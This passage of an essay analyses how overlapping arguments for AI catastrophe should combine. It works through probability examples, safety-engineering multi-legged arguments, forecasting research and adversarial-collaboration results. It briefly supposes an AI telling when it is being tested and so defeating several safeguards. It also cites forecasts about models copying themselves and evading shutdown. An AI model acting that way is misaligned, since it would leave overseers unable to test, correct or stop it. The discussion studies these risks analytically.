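In the last column, the fourth reason slightly lowers the chance of success, because by then everything looks so good that the probability of a bubble has risen from 10 to 35 percent.

Sinick proposed asking how each argument would fail. If the reasons differ, the arguments are roughly independent and the investor should go ahead, but if they would all fail for the same reason, they give little support even together. He admitted that this check comes from the tradition of looking for one strong argument, which he thought did better than his own method in cases like the bubble.

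Shared premises can be hard to find because people often don't state them. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the reasoning of speakers on the Lex Fridman Podcast, including what they said about AI as an existential risk. About two-fifths of the speakers' premises about values and definitions were implicit.

### Arguments that may be unsound

Some arguments are weak because they have a doubtful premise, though they would settle the matter if sound. Suppose *n* arguments of this kind all need one premise, which has probability *s* of being true. If it is true, each argument has probability *q* of being sound, independently of the others. Then:

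P(at least one is sound) = s × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

The part in brackets can't exceed 1, so the total can't exceed *s*, however many arguments there are.

In his example about university degrees, Sinick gave each of six arguments a 50 percent chance of surviving. This table keeps that figure and changes only what the arguments share:

| What the six arguments share | Chance that at least one is sound | Chance that all six are sound |
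|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| A premise that is 99% likely | 97.5% | 1.6% |
| A premise that is 95% likely | 93.9% | 2.0% |
| A premise that is 60% likely | 60.0% | 20.1% |
| Four share a premise that is 60% likely, two are independent | 90.0% | 7.2% |
| Everything (one argument restated six times) | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On average, three of the six arguments are sound in every row. Sharing a premise only makes them more likely to succeed or fail together. A shared premise weakens the set very little if it is almost certain. Any two arguments about AI share some premises like this, such as that people will go on using computers.

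If the shared premise is only 60 percent likely, the chance that at least one argument is sound is 50 percent with one argument, 58.3 percent with two, and 59.7 percent with three. A seventh argument of the same kind would add almost nothing. An argument that doesn't need the premise would raise the chance to 68 percent, even if it had only a 20 percent chance of being sound. So a different argument, even a rather poor one, can strengthen a case more than another good one of the same type.

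How much a shared premise weakens a set of arguments also depends on how much of the doubt about each argument comes from that premise. Suppose a reader gives each of six arguments a 10 percent chance of being sound. If the arguments are independent, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one is sound. If they share a premise that is 60 percent likely but are otherwise independent, the chance is still 40 percent, because most of the reader's doubts are about other steps. If the shared premise is 20 percent likely, the chance falls to 20 percent.

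The figures above give the chance that at least one argument is sound, not the chance of catastrophe. In Sinick's example, starting from even odds and counting each surviving argument as one bit of evidence gave the claim a probability of about 86 percent. If all six arguments need a premise that is 60 percent likely, the same calculation gives 78 percent. The shared premise lowers the chance that at least one argument survives by 38 percentage points, but it lowers the probability of the claim by only 8.

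### Two-legged arguments in safety engineering

Engineers who must show that a nuclear plant or a railway is safe have a similar problem. They sometimes give two separate arguments, called legs. One leg might be a long series of tests without a failure, and the other a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain used two legs to support a claim about its protection software.

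Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out what a second leg adds. In one example, each leg would give 90 percent confidence in a safety claim if its assumptions were true, but there is a 10 percent chance that they are false. To be cautious, they treated the claim as false whenever no leg had true assumptions. One leg then gives 81 percent confidence. More tests can't raise this above 90 percent, because they do nothing about the doubtful assumptions. The effect of a second leg depends on how often both sets of assumptions are false together:

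| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (the same as if they were independent) | 89.1% |
| 0.5% | 89.6% |

Confidence stays below 90 percent because Bloomfield and Littlewood also assumed that two good legs support the claim no more than one does. If two good legs instead made the claim certain, and the assumptions were independent, confidence would rise to 97.2 percent. The last row of the table describes a second leg designed to avoid the known weaknesses of the first. Bloomfield and Littlewood thought such a leg might be possible, but expected it to need more evidence because it could rely less on assumptions.

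In one example from *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007), two legs that each left 12 percent doubt left only 4.5 percent together. But a second leg can also lower confidence. In another example, about 10,000 tests without a failure raised confidence from 80 to 99.96 percent. A successful proof alone would have raised it to 96.6 percent, but adding the proof to the tests lowered it to 96.7 percent. In their model, software was more likely to pass the proof if the specification was wrong, so passing increased the suspicion that the specification was wrong. This resembles the investor's fourth reason. The example needed rather particular numbers, and Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether the effect occurs when real experts judge real systems.

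### Arguments that each shift the odds a little

Other arguments are weak because they are only slight evidence, even if every premise is true. Suppose someone starts with a 5 percent probability of catastrophe, or odds of 1:19, and hears six arguments that would each double the odds if heard alone:

| How the six arguments are related | Factor by which the odds rise | Probability of catastrophe |
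|---|---|---|
| All independent | 64 | 77% |
| Two different arguments, each stated in three ways | 4 | 17% |
| One argument stated in six ways | 2 | 9.5% |

The correct rule is to multiply the odds by what each argument adds once the earlier ones are known. For the third argument, for example, the factor is:

P(third argument, given the first two and that the claim is true) ÷ P(third argument, given the first two and that the claim is false)

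An argument that only restates another leaves the odds unchanged (a factor of 1), like the second newspaper that printed the same agency's story. If the second and third versions in each family of three instead multiplied the odds by 1.3 and 1.1, the two families together would raise the probability to 30 percent.

The order in which someone hears the arguments changes how much each one seems to contribute, but not their total effect. If two arguments are equivalent and either alone would double the odds, the first one heard doubles them and the second adds nothing. Two people can therefore disagree about which argument is more important just because they heard them in a different order.

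Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, the sources' errors are normally distributed and equally large, and every pair has the same correlation *r*. Then *n* sources are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, six sources are equivalent to 2.4 independent ones, and adding more sources can never raise that number above 3.3. Six one-bit arguments correlated in this way would add 2.4 bits and raise the probability from 5 to 22 percent.

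*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes two problems that arise when a person combines their own judgement with an AI system's and the two overlap. The AI's judgement adds less new information, which is a loss even to a person who accounts for the overlap. A person who treats the two judgements as independent also counts the shared information twice and makes worse decisions as a result. A reader of overlapping arguments can avoid only the double counting.

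A correction for shared premises can also be too large. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) considers reports that all come from one source, each with its own error added. Counting the agreeing reports as one independent report gives them too little weight unless they are completely dependent.

Some kinds of dependence make agreement stronger evidence. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (2015) gives a method for deciding which claims to believe when several data sources supply them. It compares how often the sources agree with how often they would if they were independent, separately for true and false claims. In one example, two sources agree on true claims as often as independent sources would, but on false claims only half as often. Their agreement therefore counts twice as much as agreement between two independent sources. Similarly, if someone who usually exaggerates dangers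 and someone who usually dismisses them both call a bridge unsafe, their warnings deserve more weight than two warnings from the first person.

In practice, nobody can estimate a separate factor for every argument given all the others, but it is easier to group the arguments that share a premise and estimate what each group adds. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) does something similar when it estimates whether AI systems are conscious. Its indicators affect the result only through the broader features they are evidence for, so many similar indicators can at most establish one feature. The model still treats the indicators within each group as independent, which its designers call unrealistic, so grouping reduces double counting but doesn't eliminate it.

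### One bit for all the weak arguments

In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, the LessWrong user Logan Zoellner counts all the weak arguments for AI catastrophe together as one bit of evidence because, in Zoellner's view, most of them rephrase the same thought. That thought is that AGI will be powerful and powerful systems can do unpredictable things, so AGI could doom us. Zoellner calls an argument bad if it is a long list of claims with little evidence, and ignores it.

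Zoellner starts from 13 percent, the price on the prediction market Manifold for AI wiping out humanity before 2100, and reports that one bit of evidence raises this to 30 percent. The correct figure is 23 percent. A probability of 13 percent means odds of 13:87, and one bit doubles these to 26:87, which is a probability of 26/113. Zoellner's 30 percent is 26/87, which is the odds, not the probability. Two independent bits would give 37 percent, three 54 percent, and ten over 99 percent, so the number of independent bits affects the result far more than this error does.

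One bit is a reasonable total if the weak arguments all restate the same thought. But an argument about terrorists using AI needs different premises from one about AI systems seizing power, so someone who already knows one should still learn something from the other. Ten fully independent arguments could also total about one bit if each multiplied the odds by only 1.07. Anyone defending Zoellner's total therefore has to say whether the arguments repeat each other or each provide very little evidence, because a new, unrelated argument could make a large difference in the first case but probably not in the second.

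Zoellner's starting point raises another double-counting problem. People who bet on Manifold have presumably heard that AGI might be dangerous, so the market price may already reflect the weak arguments. Zoellner recognises this and presents the higher figure as the estimate that would follow if no bettor had heard of the danger. If all of them had, and had weighed it correctly, the estimate should stay at 13 percent.

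Commenters also doubted the price because people who bet on extinction can't collect their winnings if they are right. Zoellner answered that other markets and expert surveys give similar figures, and that this suggests none of these methods is badly wrong. A commenter replied that the agreement only suggests the methods are highly correlated. This is the same problem as with the investor's colleagues, and readers can't tell from Zoellner's post how independently the bettors and the experts formed their views.

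### The demand for a short argument

Zoellner asked readers for a better argument, one or two sentences long, that made only self-evident or evidence-backed claims. Zoellner wanted it short because every added detail is another thing that has to be true. The model was an argument that nuclear power costs more than solar power only because regulators require nuclear power to be as safe as possible, so it can never be cheaper. Someone who disagrees can ask how much of the cost comes from regulation, or whether other countries build reactors for less.

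One commenter objected that the length of an argument depends largely on the premises the speaker and listener already share. A newcomer needs many more sentences than a specialist, and some of those sentences only explain what the argument means. Another commenter agreed that explanations don't make an argument less likely to be right, but pointed out that a necessary premise can still be false if it is left unstated. The probability that the argument is right depends on how many necessary premises it has and how probable each one is.

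This distinction matters for a finding in *Why They Disagree* that pessimistic conclusions on the podcast had an average of 5.85 premises behind them, more than optimistic or neutral ones. The extra premises would make the conclusions less probable if they were further necessary steps and more probable if they were additional reasons, but a count alone doesn't show which they were.

Zoellner treated one long reply as a chain of about ten necessary steps, and said that even if each was 75 percent likely, the chance that all were true would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 5 percent. The reply's writer answered that the points dealt with different factors, and that in some places any one of several possibilities would be enough. The calculation also assumes that the points are independent. Shared premises make it less likely that at least one of several claims is true, but more likely that all of them are.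 If the ten points all depend on one premise that is 80 percent likely but are otherwise independent, and each is still 75 percent likely overall, the chance that all ten are true rises from 6 to 42 percent.

Zoellner therefore treated the weak arguments as dependent, which limited them to one bit of evidence in total, and the ten points as independent, which reduced their joint probability to 5 percent. Both assumptions make catastrophe look less likely. They could both be correct, since they concern different sets of claims, but Zoellner gave a reason only for assuming dependence.

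Another commenter made the opposite mistake, thinking that there were dozens of independent ways for AI to cause a mass extinction, each with about a 10 percent chance, so at least one was more than 99 percent likely. Some people might survive a mass extinction, so it might not count as an AI catastrophe. Passing 99 percent also takes 44 independent ways, while two dozen would give 92 percent. If all of them depended on the same premise, such as AI becoming powerful enough to do this kind of damage, and that premise was 60 percent likely, the chance of at least one happening could not exceed 60 percent.

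Zoellner replied with the reverse argument, that there are dozens of ways for AI to prevent a mass extinction. A person with a thousand bad possibilities and a person with a thousand good ones would then be no better placed than a survey or a market. This is a fair answer to someone who only counts possibilities. But benefits offset dangers only if they address those dangers, and an AI that cures malaria doesn't stop another AI from starting a war.

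### The case for survival

One respondent granted that the arguments for doom are incomplete or bad, but said the same of the arguments for survival. He or she compared the debate to people arguing, before the internal combustion engine was invented, about whether humans could survive driving a speedboat at ninety miles an hour, which turned out to depend on the engineering and the driver. The respondent thought that until people examine specific kinds of AGI and specific plans for controlling it, their estimates mostly reflect the views they started with.

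One bit of evidence takes Zoellner from 13 to 23 percent. It would take someone from 50 percent, where this writer started for lack of any relevant precedent, to 67 percent. They would agree completely about the arguments and still be 44 points apart. A critic of starting at 50 percent warned that it would lead people to worry about everything they could imagine, so anyone who starts there needs something that sets AI apart from other possible dangers. Weak arguments can help with this, but only if similar arguments can't be made about every other new technology.

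Arguments for survival can also share premises. Suppose developers protect an AI system with three safeguards, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three safeguards will fail in one case in a thousand. But if there is a 5 percent chance that something defeats all three, such as the system being able to tell when people are testing it, the chance of total failure is at least fifty times as high. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reviews a sample of alignment techniques for failures they have in common, and recommends that researchers favour techniques likely to fail in different circumstances from the leading techniques.

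Developers who write formal arguments that an AI system is safe have the same choice as the nuclear engineers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of such an argument, about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, that required several independent claims to be true. It suggested that high confidence in each claim would be very hard to reach, and that several diverse arguments for the same conclusion might do better. By the same arithmetic, these arguments would help much less if one mistaken assumption about the system could invalidate them all.

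### What one refutation should do to the rest

One commenter told three of the people who had offered Zoellner arguments that they had all left out the same step. They had explained why AI would be powerful, or how it could kill people, but not why it would want to. If the commenter was right, these arguments fail Sinick's test, because they all fail at the same step. One of the three replied that some catastrophes need no such motive. A person could use a narrow AI system to develop a virus, an AI in control of the whole planet could make a disastrous error, or an AI arms race could lead to a world war. Since these scenarios don't depend on the disputed step, they add more to the case than another account of what a hostile AI could do.

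When critics do refute an argument, the effect on the others depends on where the fault was. This table returns to the six arguments that each have a 50 percent chance of being sound. It shows the chance that at least one of the other five is sound after someone investigates the first:

| What the investigation finds | Six independent arguments | Shared premise, 95% likely | Shared premise, 60% likely |
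|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 96.9% | 92.7% | 60.0% |
| The first argument is unsound, for an unknown reason | 96.9% | 87.9% | 20.0% |
| It is unsound because of a step that only it uses | 96.9% | 92.7% | 60.0% |
| It is unsound because the shared premise is false | (no shared premise) | 0% | 0% |
| It is sound | 96.9% | 97.6% | Over 99.9% |

If the shared premise is 60 percent likely and the first argument turns out to be unsound for an unknown reason, there is an 80 percent chance that the premise is false. Someone who answers "I have five more arguments" should then be much less confident than before. The same answer is reasonable if the fault was in a step that only the first argument used. Beckstead is therefore right to advise rechecking the remaining arguments after a bad failure, and the first thing to check is whether they use the step that failed.

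Refuting one argument can also affect others that share no premise with it. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that engineers who discover one false assumption may conclude that they don't understand the system well, and so trust their other assumptions less. The same reasoning applies to Soares's point about human competence, since people's failure to solve one problem is evidence about how they will handle the next.

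Confirming one argument likewise makes the others more probable. If the first proves sound, the shared premise must be true, and the probability that each of the others is sound rises from 50 to 83 percent. Research on a doubtful premise that many arguments share is therefore more useful than research on a step that only one of them needs, whether it supports or undermines the premise. For instrumental convergence, the premise to study is the catastrophic form, because the arguments that need it all fail if Thorstad's or Svarc's objections to it are correct. The weak form is so likely to be true that sharing it barely weakens the set of arguments.

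## What evidence says about the two ways of judging

Probability theory shows how much a set of arguments should change someone's mind if they judge each one correctly. People often misjudge arguments, so we also need to know whether people who weigh many considerations do better in practice than people who follow one model. The best-known evidence comes from political forecasting.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

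From 1984 to 2003 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists, to predict political and economic events, such as whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position, and the experts divided ten points among them according to how likely they thought each was. PanAm Post's *Why Experts Almost Always Get It Wrong* (2019) gives the number of predictions as roughly 28,000, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives it as more than 82,000. The larger number probably counts the three outcomes separately.

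Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, the events they call 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who gives every government the average chance of losing power can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all.

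As a group, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing and worse than a statistical model. Some did better than others, and Tetlock traced the difference to how they thought. He called the two groups foxes and hedgehogs, after a line of Greek poetry quoted by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, foxes used many analytical tools, drew on diverse sources and often said "however", while hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover". LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment* that foxes consistently beat hedgehogs, who predicted too much change.

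Foxes reason much as Sinick and Karnofsky recommend, so the result gives their advice some support. But Tetlock compared experts who already reasoned differently and didn't assign them methods, so foxes may have done better because they were more self-critical. Someone can also offer a single explicit argument without being a hedgehog. Carlsmith argued from one chain of premises, but he gave moderate probabilities to most of them and published his doubts. The statistical model that predicted better than the experts was also more explicit than any of them.

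Tetlock's later research made forecasting look more promising. His Good Judgment Project entered a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and did far better than the agency had thought possible. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock credited the result to choosing the right people, letting them interact, training them, and using an "extremizing" algorithm, which moves a group's combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent. Extremizing makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose five people start from even odds and each finds independent evidence that justifies an estimate of 70 percent. Their average forecast is 70 percent, but their combined evidence justifies almost 99 percent. If all five had relied on the same report, 70 percent would be right.

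It is unclear how far these findings apply to an event without precedent. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note that most evidence about skilled forecasting comes from geopolitical questions that settle within two years. They cite later work by Tetlock in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat simple extrapolation on some questions but were much less accurate than over short periods. AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how this performance declines on more unusual ones.

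The finding that hedgehogs predict too much change also gives us only limited reason to dismiss forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose one country in a hundred has a revolution each year. A forecaster who gives every country a 1 percent chance will be well calibrated but will give no warning about the country where the revolution happens. We can't tell from an average score over many questions how someone will do on the rare question that matters most. Wiblin had the same worry about cluster thinking.

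### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters with excellent general records have done badly on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but several of his forecasts were also too slow.

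| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
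| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Earlier forecasts also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

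That was the only success among the five settled predictions in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the loudest public claims about AI. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This record conflicts less with Todd's than it seems to. The ledger counts a prediction as a miss even if the event happens soon after the deadline, and Todd found that what company leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18. Loud predictions are also likely to be more extreme than typical ones.

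These results count against regression to normality, Karnofsky's idea that stranger conclusions need more robust support, at least in forecasts of AI capabilities. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate seen since 2024 or return to the earlier, more normal one. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so any weight he gave the normal rate made his forecasts worse. He also underestimated how quickly scores rise when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. On such a scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20, so a forecaster who keeps expecting two-point gains will soon guess far too low.

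However, the five misses all come from one period in which AI improved quickly, so they are closer to one large failure than to five independent ones. A cluster thinker could also have given the recent trend more weight without abandoning the method, since the trend was well measured.

Expecting things to stay normal worked better for predictions about society than for predictions about technology. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture. For example, he expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological blocs. *AI 2027*, a later scenario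 by Kokotajlo and others, has been roughly right about technology but wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026.

The capability forecasts test whether AI will become powerful, but a catastrophe also depends on whether AI will have dangerous goals and whether people will fail to control it, which the forecasts don't test. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also a weak test. If a worrier had given a catastrophe by now a 1 percent chance and a sceptic 0.001 percent, the likelihood ratio between their views would be about 0.99, which only slightly favours the sceptic.

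### The questions that divide sceptics and worriers

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, has tried to find earlier events that would help settle the dispute. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament that began this work. Specialists and superforecasters argued about threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

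Rosenberg and colleagues then brought together 11 AI sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. The two groups spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 discussing the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not a permanent loss of control that left a large population alive. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, and the median worried participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of those six attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had begun to respond to AI, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

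Each side could summarise the other's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on other subjects, and found that about 34 percent reported a change in beliefs, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers.

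The sceptics, worriers and organisers thought of about 250 questions that might divide the two sides, mostly ones that events would settle by 2030, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising. The best one for reducing disagreement concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The table gives the answers of two opponents, under the aliases the study used, for whom the question had its median effect:

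| | Chance that testers find these abilities | Risk of catastrophe if they do | Risk of catastrophe if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (worrier) | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Their estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. If testers find the abilities, Yael will become more worried, Blake's estimate will hardly change, and the gap will grow to about 30 points. If they don't, the gap will shrink to about 19 points. Both people think testers are more likely not to find the abilities, so on average the gap should shrink by about one point, or 5 percent.

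Twenty questions of this kind might not close the gap, because the answers would overlap. An AI that could copy itself, for example, would probably have other alarming abilities too. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would respond to several results at once.

A single premise could explain a large disagreement. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Alice gives extinction a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 40 percent. Both think it 90 percent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 percent likely otherwise. But Alice gives such growth a 1 percent chance and Bob 44 percent, so once they see whether it happens, they will almost completely agree. The paper suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would settle most of their disagreement, because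 otherwise they would already disagree less. Alice and Bob show that this isn't always true, but the study's real participants did not find such a question. When they considered explosive growth by 2070, ten thought it would be a sign of higher risk, eight of lower risk, and four of neither.

The two groups differed more about events after 2030. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in every relevant field, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Both groups gave AI a roughly 90 percent chance of outperforming humans in most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median worrier expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances that AI would cause extinction or other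 severe harm within the next thousand years, with the worriers at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent.

The final estimates of 20 and 0.12 percent differ by a factor of about 167, but several moderate differences could produce that gap. A difference of a factor of 3.6 on each of four necessary steps would be enough. One step can still matter more than the others, as it did when superforecasters considered Carlsmith's premises. That exercise included direct questions about the later steps, whereas Rosenberg and colleagues looked for evidence that would arrive by 2030. Their result suggests that no early event will settle the dispute, but it doesn't show how many long-term premises divide the two sides.

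Differences in how people reason may also affect several of these premises at once. Worriers gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the worriers argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Carlsmith's list and Soares's differ in the same way.

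Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about whether to trust the worriers' long arguments. One suggested that worriers need theory because they are predicting a break with all previous experience. Another accepted this but said that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and thought that an argument's failure to persuade skilled forecasters was strong evidence against it. Both points have some force, since the worriers' need for an argument doesn't make it reliable. But several sceptics had based their low estimates partly on slow AI progress, and Todd's results are a reason to trust those sceptics less about the pace of progress.

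Some well-known topics hardly changed either side's estimates. The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate if researchers published four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing convergent instrumental goals, which one worrier thought would not be very difficult to demonstrate. The unchanged estimates make sense if most people already accept the weak form of instrumental convergence and disagree about the catastrophic form. AI solving novel maths problems by 2030 would also have mattered little. The median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12 percent if it happened and 0.1 percent if it didn't, and the median worrier at 20 and 24 percent. So the recent breakthroughs in mathematics, which surprised almost everyone, may do little to bring the two sides together.

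### What persuades people

Grace and Young compiled the ten arguments for AI Impacts and tested them on about 570 Americans. In the main round, 500 people estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each person then read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and gave a new estimate. Twenty percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it, and the rest kept it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

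Some of this movement was probably noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice. The ratings were also hard to interpret. Grace and Young included a control argument, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third out of eleven for how compelling people found it, but third from last for how much it raised their estimates. One commenter thought that people might have found it a good argument about music, and the question was vague enough to make that a reasonable reading. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

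The arguments that raised estimates most were about human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and loss of control via speed. None of these depends on instrumental convergence, but their popularity doesn't show that their premises are true. The argument from expert opinion did worst. A commenter explained that it gives experts' estimates of around 5 percent, so people who started higher had a reason to lower theirs. Their lower estimates therefore don't show that the argument failed. In an early round that included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them.

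A live event had a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) describes a talk followed by a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who already knew the subject changed their minds less, as we would expect if they had heard the arguments before. But people who choose to attend such an event may be unusually open to its message. A good speaker can also persuade an audience of a false claim.

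Grace and Young showed each person only one argument. Obermaier and Koch, in *The paradox of argument strength*, tested what happens when people read several together. In four experiments, each with between 118 and 172 people, they compared one strong argument for a proposal with the same argument preceded by three or four others. For the railway, the strong argument was that passengers would save half an hour, and the weak ones were that the ride would be quieter, with fewer curves and less vibration. The table shows average support on a scale from 1 to 5:

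| Proposal | Strong argument alone | With clearly weak arguments | With moderately strong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | 3.88 | Not tested | 4.22 |
| Rerouting a railway | 3.75 | 3.47 | Not tested |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 | Not tested |
| Having an annual health check | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

Adding moderately strong arguments to a strong one made the case more persuasive, but adding clearly weak ones made it less persuasive, as if people had averaged the arguments' strength. Obermaier and Koch had meant the extra arguments about the cultural centre to be weak, and called them moderate only after participants rated them fairly highly. The health-check experiment is better evidence because it was designed to test both effects. All four experiments used topics that participants cared little about, and the strong argument always came last. People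 might respond differently to arguments about human extinction.

Letting weak arguments dilute a strong one is usually a mistake when the arguments are independent evidence for a factual claim. Suppose the odds of a claim are 1:10, a strong argument multiplies them by 10, and three weak ones multiply them by 1.2 each. The strong argument alone raises the probability to 50 percent, and all four raise it to 63 percent. Someone who averaged the four ratios would multiply the odds by only 3.4 and end up at 25 percent. One good reason to lose confidence on reading weak arguments is that an advocate who includes them may have run out of better ones. This is evidence about the advocate's search, so it matters less if the advocate was trying to list every argument, good or bad, as AI Impacts did.

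People can also give a list of arguments too much credit, as readers did in a study by Yousif and colleagues when four articles cited the same expert. Obermaier and Koch advise leaving out clearly weak arguments when trying to persuade others. Someone who wants an accurate estimate should keep them but count each one only for what it adds to the rest.
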